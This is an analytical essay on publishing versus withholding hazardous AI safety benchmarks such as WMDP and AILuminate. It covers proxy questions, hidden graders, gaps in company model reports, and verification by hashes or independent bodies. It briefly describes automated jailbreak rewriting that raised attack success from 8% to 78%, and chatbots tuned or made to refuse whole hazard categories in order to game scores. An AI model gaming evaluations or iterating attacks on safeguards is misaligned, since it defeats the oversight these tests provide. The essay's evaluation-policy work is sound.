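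| Form of release | Repeating the result | Checking what the test measures | Building on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Anyone can, if the model is available | Anyone can | Anyone can |
| Redacted | Only for the questions that remain | Partly, from those questions | Partly |
| Gated | Approved people can | Approved people can | Approved people can, within their agreement |
| Results only | Nobody outside can | Only from the laboratory's description | Very little |
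| None | Nobody outside can | Nobody outside can | Nobody outside can |

Outsiders may not be able to repeat a result even if the full test is released. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that a company may have tested a private version of its model or run the model with private software.

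If a laboratory removes the most dangerous questions from a test before publishing it, an outsider who runs the rest will probably get a different score from the laboratory's, and cannot tell whether the missing questions or a mistake caused the difference. The laboratory can avoid this by also publishing its score on the public questions alone.

### Keeping a test out of training data

Laboratories also keep harmless tests private, because a published test can end up in the training data of the models it measures. A model trained on the answers may score well even if it handles the subject poorly. A developer can also tune a model to handle a known list of requests while leaving it vulnerable to new ones.

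This has already happened to some openly published sets of harmful requests. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection, is open to everyone and that developers commonly use it to build language models. That is good for safety if the models learn to refuse such requests, but a high refusal rate on WildGuardMix is then weak evidence of how a model would handle a request it has never seen.

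Whether a laboratory can eventually publish a test depends on why it kept the test secret. If the only worry was that the questions would end up in training data, the laboratory can publish them when it stops using them. But answers that could help someone make a weapon may be just as dangerous after the test is retired.

### WMDP's public stand-ins for dangerous questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The researchers published the questions because governments and AI companies kept most such tests private, which made it hard for anyone else to study or reduce the risk.

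To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge close to it. A question might cover an earlier step in the same line of research, a less hazardous topic in the same field, or one component of an attack. The team removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped the team check that publication complied with American export controls.

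The method works only if a model's score on the public questions indicates what it knows about the dangerous ones. Li and colleagues could test this because they had kept 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. Each of two models scored similarly on the public and private questions. The team then used unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge, and the scores on both sets fell together.

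This is useful evidence, and better than most proxy tests have. But it covers only two fairly small models, and a model that scored 65% on the 122 questions could plausibly have a true score about 8 percentage points higher or lower. The same project wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the agreement does not show that either set predicts whether a model could help with a real attack.

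Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a plan. They also warn that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorised the answers.

Because the questions were public, anyone could repeat Li and colleagues' comparison of four unlearning methods. Their own method reduced one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, and in a separate experiment, further training restored the computer-attack knowledge that the method had removed. If the questions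 had been private, outsiders would have had to accept these results without checking them.

### AILuminate's hidden questions and hidden graders

AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests. It is run by MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons capable of mass harm. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons commissioned 24,000 requests and split them randomly into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each.

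The terms published in early 2025 let anyone download a tenth of the practice set under an open licence, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it. It also holds other test requests in reserve and can rotate them into the official set.

Because the requests were divided at random, a chatbot should do about equally well on both sets. Its developer can therefore use the practice set to estimate its official result in advance, much more reliably than from a few examples chosen by hand. If a chatbot does much better on the practice requests, its developer has probably tuned it to them.

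Outsiders have a harder time checking the grading. Several AI models judge whether each reply is acceptable, and MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses, what it trained them on or how it combines their outputs. It fears that a developer could use the same graders as a filter inside a chatbot, which would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. This fear is reasonable, but Ghosh and colleagues believe that grading mistakes are the largest source of error in the results. The graders tend to label acceptable replies as harmful. MLCommons estimates the size of the error, but outside researchers cannot examine the graders to see which replies they mislabel.

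Even if the test is kept secret, a developer could game it by training a chatbot to refuse to discuss the hazard categories at all, since these are public. MLCommons therefore discourages this and can permanently ban a system whose developer breaks the organization's rules.

### What the companies' reports leave out

AI companies usually publish the results of their own weapons-related tests in a report released with a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of these reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available at the time.

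Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question. None fully described how the company had tried to get the best performance from its model, or stated what result would have changed its conclusion about the risk.

One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. According to the report, it tested knowledge of specific steps towards a weapon. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or whether a general summary would count as a correct answer. Without those details, outsiders can learn very little from a score on such a test.

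Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. On one test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison overstates Gemini's relative performance. Even so, readers of the original report would have learned that Gemini had improved, but not that it already performed at about expert level.

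The third example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick one correct answer to each question and reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

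OpenAI had no obvious way to avoid this, since SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report. But the episode shows why somebody outside the company needs to be able to run the test. Repeating OpenAI's procedure exactly would have produced 59% again. SecureBio found the difference because it had the questions, could use both models, and changed the procedure.

#### How far danger explains the gaps

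Before finalising their assessments, Reed and colleagues sent them to the three companies' safety teams and considered any objections. The companies had already said publicly what they intended to disclose. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic had promised to publish key information about its tests, "not including sensitive details", and OpenAI had promised to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model.

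Danger is a good reason to withhold the name of a virus or a step in a laboratory procedure, but it does not explain why a report would omit the margin of error or the experts' scores, which Reed and colleagues found in published papers. It also seems a weak reason to give no example. In 2024 OpenAI published an example with the sensitive parts removed, and McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample redaction that hides the pathogen and the procedure but still shows what kind of answer the test requires and how difficult the question is.

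The risk that a published question will end up in training data is also a weak reason for withholding it, because publishing one question out of 33 would barely affect the score. Some descriptions of how a company got the best performance from its model might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest giving these to an independent body that can publicly confirm that the company followed good practice.

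The study's three researchers had all helped to write STREAM, and they applied it to reports published before it existed. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements, and that three reports may not represent the industry. They found that reporting had become more detailed over time.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) addresses some of these complaints. It gives results on the Virology Capabilities Test for text questions only, and states that 172 of the 279 questions require images and that experts scored 21.1% on the other 107. It also states that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether a model could help someone carry out an entire attack. None of these details would help an attacker, and without them a reader could easily mistake the score for a direct measure of danger.

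### How much harm would publication add?

Disagreements about publishing a test are usually about what new things it would let an attacker do. If the same facts are already easy to find, publication adds little. Li and colleagues used this argument to justify publishing some of their biology questions, which cover knowledge an unskilled person could find through routine online searches. The argument is weaker for a well-organised collection, because it is more useful than the scattered originals.

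The likely readers also matter. An answer key probably most helps people with enough training to follow the answers but not enough to work them out. A professional virologist may learn nothing from it, and a complete beginner may not understand it.

Sceptics reply that attackers struggle mainly to obtain equipment and materials, so knowledge alone adds little danger. Li and colleagues answer that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce this obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get around it. Both points are plausible, but they do not show how much danger any particular set of questions would add.

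Lists of harmful requests help someone get around a chatbot's safeguards but do not contain the dangerous answers. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used software that repeatedly rewrote requests to make them more effective. In one case, the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Someone with such software would gain little from an old public list. A new list of requests that defeat a current model would be more useful, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

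Publication is permanent, as it was for LAION-5B, whereas a laboratory that starts with restricted access can still publish later.

#### A worked example

Suppose the California company with 200 virology questions is deciding whether to publish them with their answers. The following numbers are invented. The chance of a successful attack with a virus over the next ten years is 1%, or 10,000 in a million. The answers would help attackers, raising that chance by 100 in a million. Outside researchers would use the questions to improve safeguards, lowering it by 200 in a million. Full publication would therefore lower the chance by 100 in a million overall.

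The company could instead give the questions only to vetted researchers. Suppose this keeps 80% of the research benefit and 5% of the harm. The chance of an attack would then fall by 160 − 5 = 155 in a million, so restricted access would be the better choice. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Fall in the chance with full publication, per million | Fall with restricted access, per million | Better choice |
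|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100 | 155 | Restricted access |
| The answers raise the chance by only 10 in a million | 190 | About 160 | Full publication |
| The answers raise it by 300 in a million | −100 (a rise) | 145 | Restricted access |
| Slow vetting preserves only 50% of the research benefit | 100 | 95 | Full publication, narrowly |
| An approved researcher leaks all the answers | 100 | 60 | Full publication |

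With the other original numbers unchanged, full publication is better only if the answers raise the chance of an attack by less than about 42 in a million. The number of people an attack would kill does not affect the choice, as long as the attacks caused and prevented would be equally deadly. People who disagree about what to do with the questions are therefore more likely to disagree about how much the answers would help an attacker or how much research would survive the vetting.

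Uncertainty about how much the answers would add to the chance of an attack favours restriction. If the company thinks they are equally likely to add 10 or 300 in a million, full publication lowers the overall chance by an average of 45 in a million, and restricted access by about 152. Restricted access also gives the company time to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

The company could get some evidence from a harmless experiment. It could ask volunteers with some biology training to troubleshoot a safe laboratory procedure, and give half of them a comparable answer key. If the key made little difference, that would support publication. The result would only be a guide, because a determined attacker may work for months, while a volunteer may stop after an afternoon.

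The example is less useful for child sexual abuse material, because the law usually decides the matter.

### Checking a test that stays secret

#### An independent body repeats the test

A laboratory that cannot publish its material can let a trusted outsider examine it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give any sensitive details they omit from a report to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

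The value of the statement depends on what the outsider did. An outsider who only reads the company's description can confirm that the method sounds sensible. One who runs the test can discover that the score is wrong, and one who also changes the method can discover, as SecureBio did, that the score is misleading. A useful statement would therefore make clear which of these the outsider did, who paid for the work, and whether the company could have stopped publication of an unfavourable result.

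The outsider does not always need a copy of the material, because remote execution can work here as it does for the Polish hotline's abuse images. An outsider that receives a copy becomes another custodian someone could steal the material from.

Appointing a checker preserves much of the ability to repeat a result and some of the ability to question it, but it shuts out criticism from people nobody thought to appoint. For example, a doctoral student in another country might notice that the answer to a question is out of date, but not if only one institute can see the questions.

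#### A published hash fixes the questions in advance

A laboratory can use a cryptographic hash to show that it did not change its test after seeing the results. Before testing the model, the laboratory puts the questions, answers and scoring rules in one file, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes the file's hash. An auditor who later receives the file can check it against that hash.

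The same file could contain the score at which the laboratory would consider the model dangerous. This would help with one of the gaps Reed and colleagues found, which was that no report had clearly stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The laboratory could publish this threshold, because a number such as 60% is not hazardous.

The hash does not show that the questions are good. A laboratory could also prepare ten tests, publish ten hashes and report only the most reassuring result. To prevent that, the laboratory should report a score for every hash it has published or explain why there is none.

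#### Harmless questions that match the secret ones

A laboratory can pair each dangerous question with a harmless one of similar format and difficulty, and publish only the harmless ones. Outsiders can then see what kind of reasoning the test requires and run part of it themselves.

AILuminate can match its public and official sets by dividing requests between them at random, because it hides the official set mainly to stop developers from tuning their models to it. A laboratory that hides questions because they are dangerous cannot do this, because its secret questions will always be more hazardous than its public ones. A model might also refuse the dangerous questions and answer the harmless ones, even if it could answer both equally well.

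The laboratory therefore needs to show that scores on the two halves correlate. Li and colleagues did this for two models. A custodian with a private set could do it for 30 or 40 models of different sizes from different companies, and publish both scores for each. If the two scores matched closely, outsiders would have good reason to rely on the public half. The custodian would need to repeat the comparison as models improved, because a new model could learn the harmless material from the internet without gaining the more dangerous knowledge.

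#### Publication after a delay

Delaying publication works best when the danger is temporary. Microsoft's team waited for DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening before publishing its paper, and still restricted the most sensitive data.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

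The statement says that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Once most organisations have done the same, publishing the methods should be much less dangerous, though attackers might still be able to read old encrypted messages they had saved. The companies have not said whether or when they will publish.

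For now, outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or build on the methods. This loss is easier to accept because defenders already know to replace the vulnerable systems, and they can do so without knowing how the attack works.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that cryptography has become strong largely through open research and repeated attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

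If other people can make the same discovery, secrecy only gives defenders time to prepare, and it is worthwhile only if they use that time. This also applies to a virology answer key, since another team of experts could write a similar one. But a laboratory with such a key usually has no equivalent of a new encryption standard to wait for. Unless it decides in advance what would make publication safe enough, such as better DNA screening or a widely available vaccine, the delay could easily become permanent.
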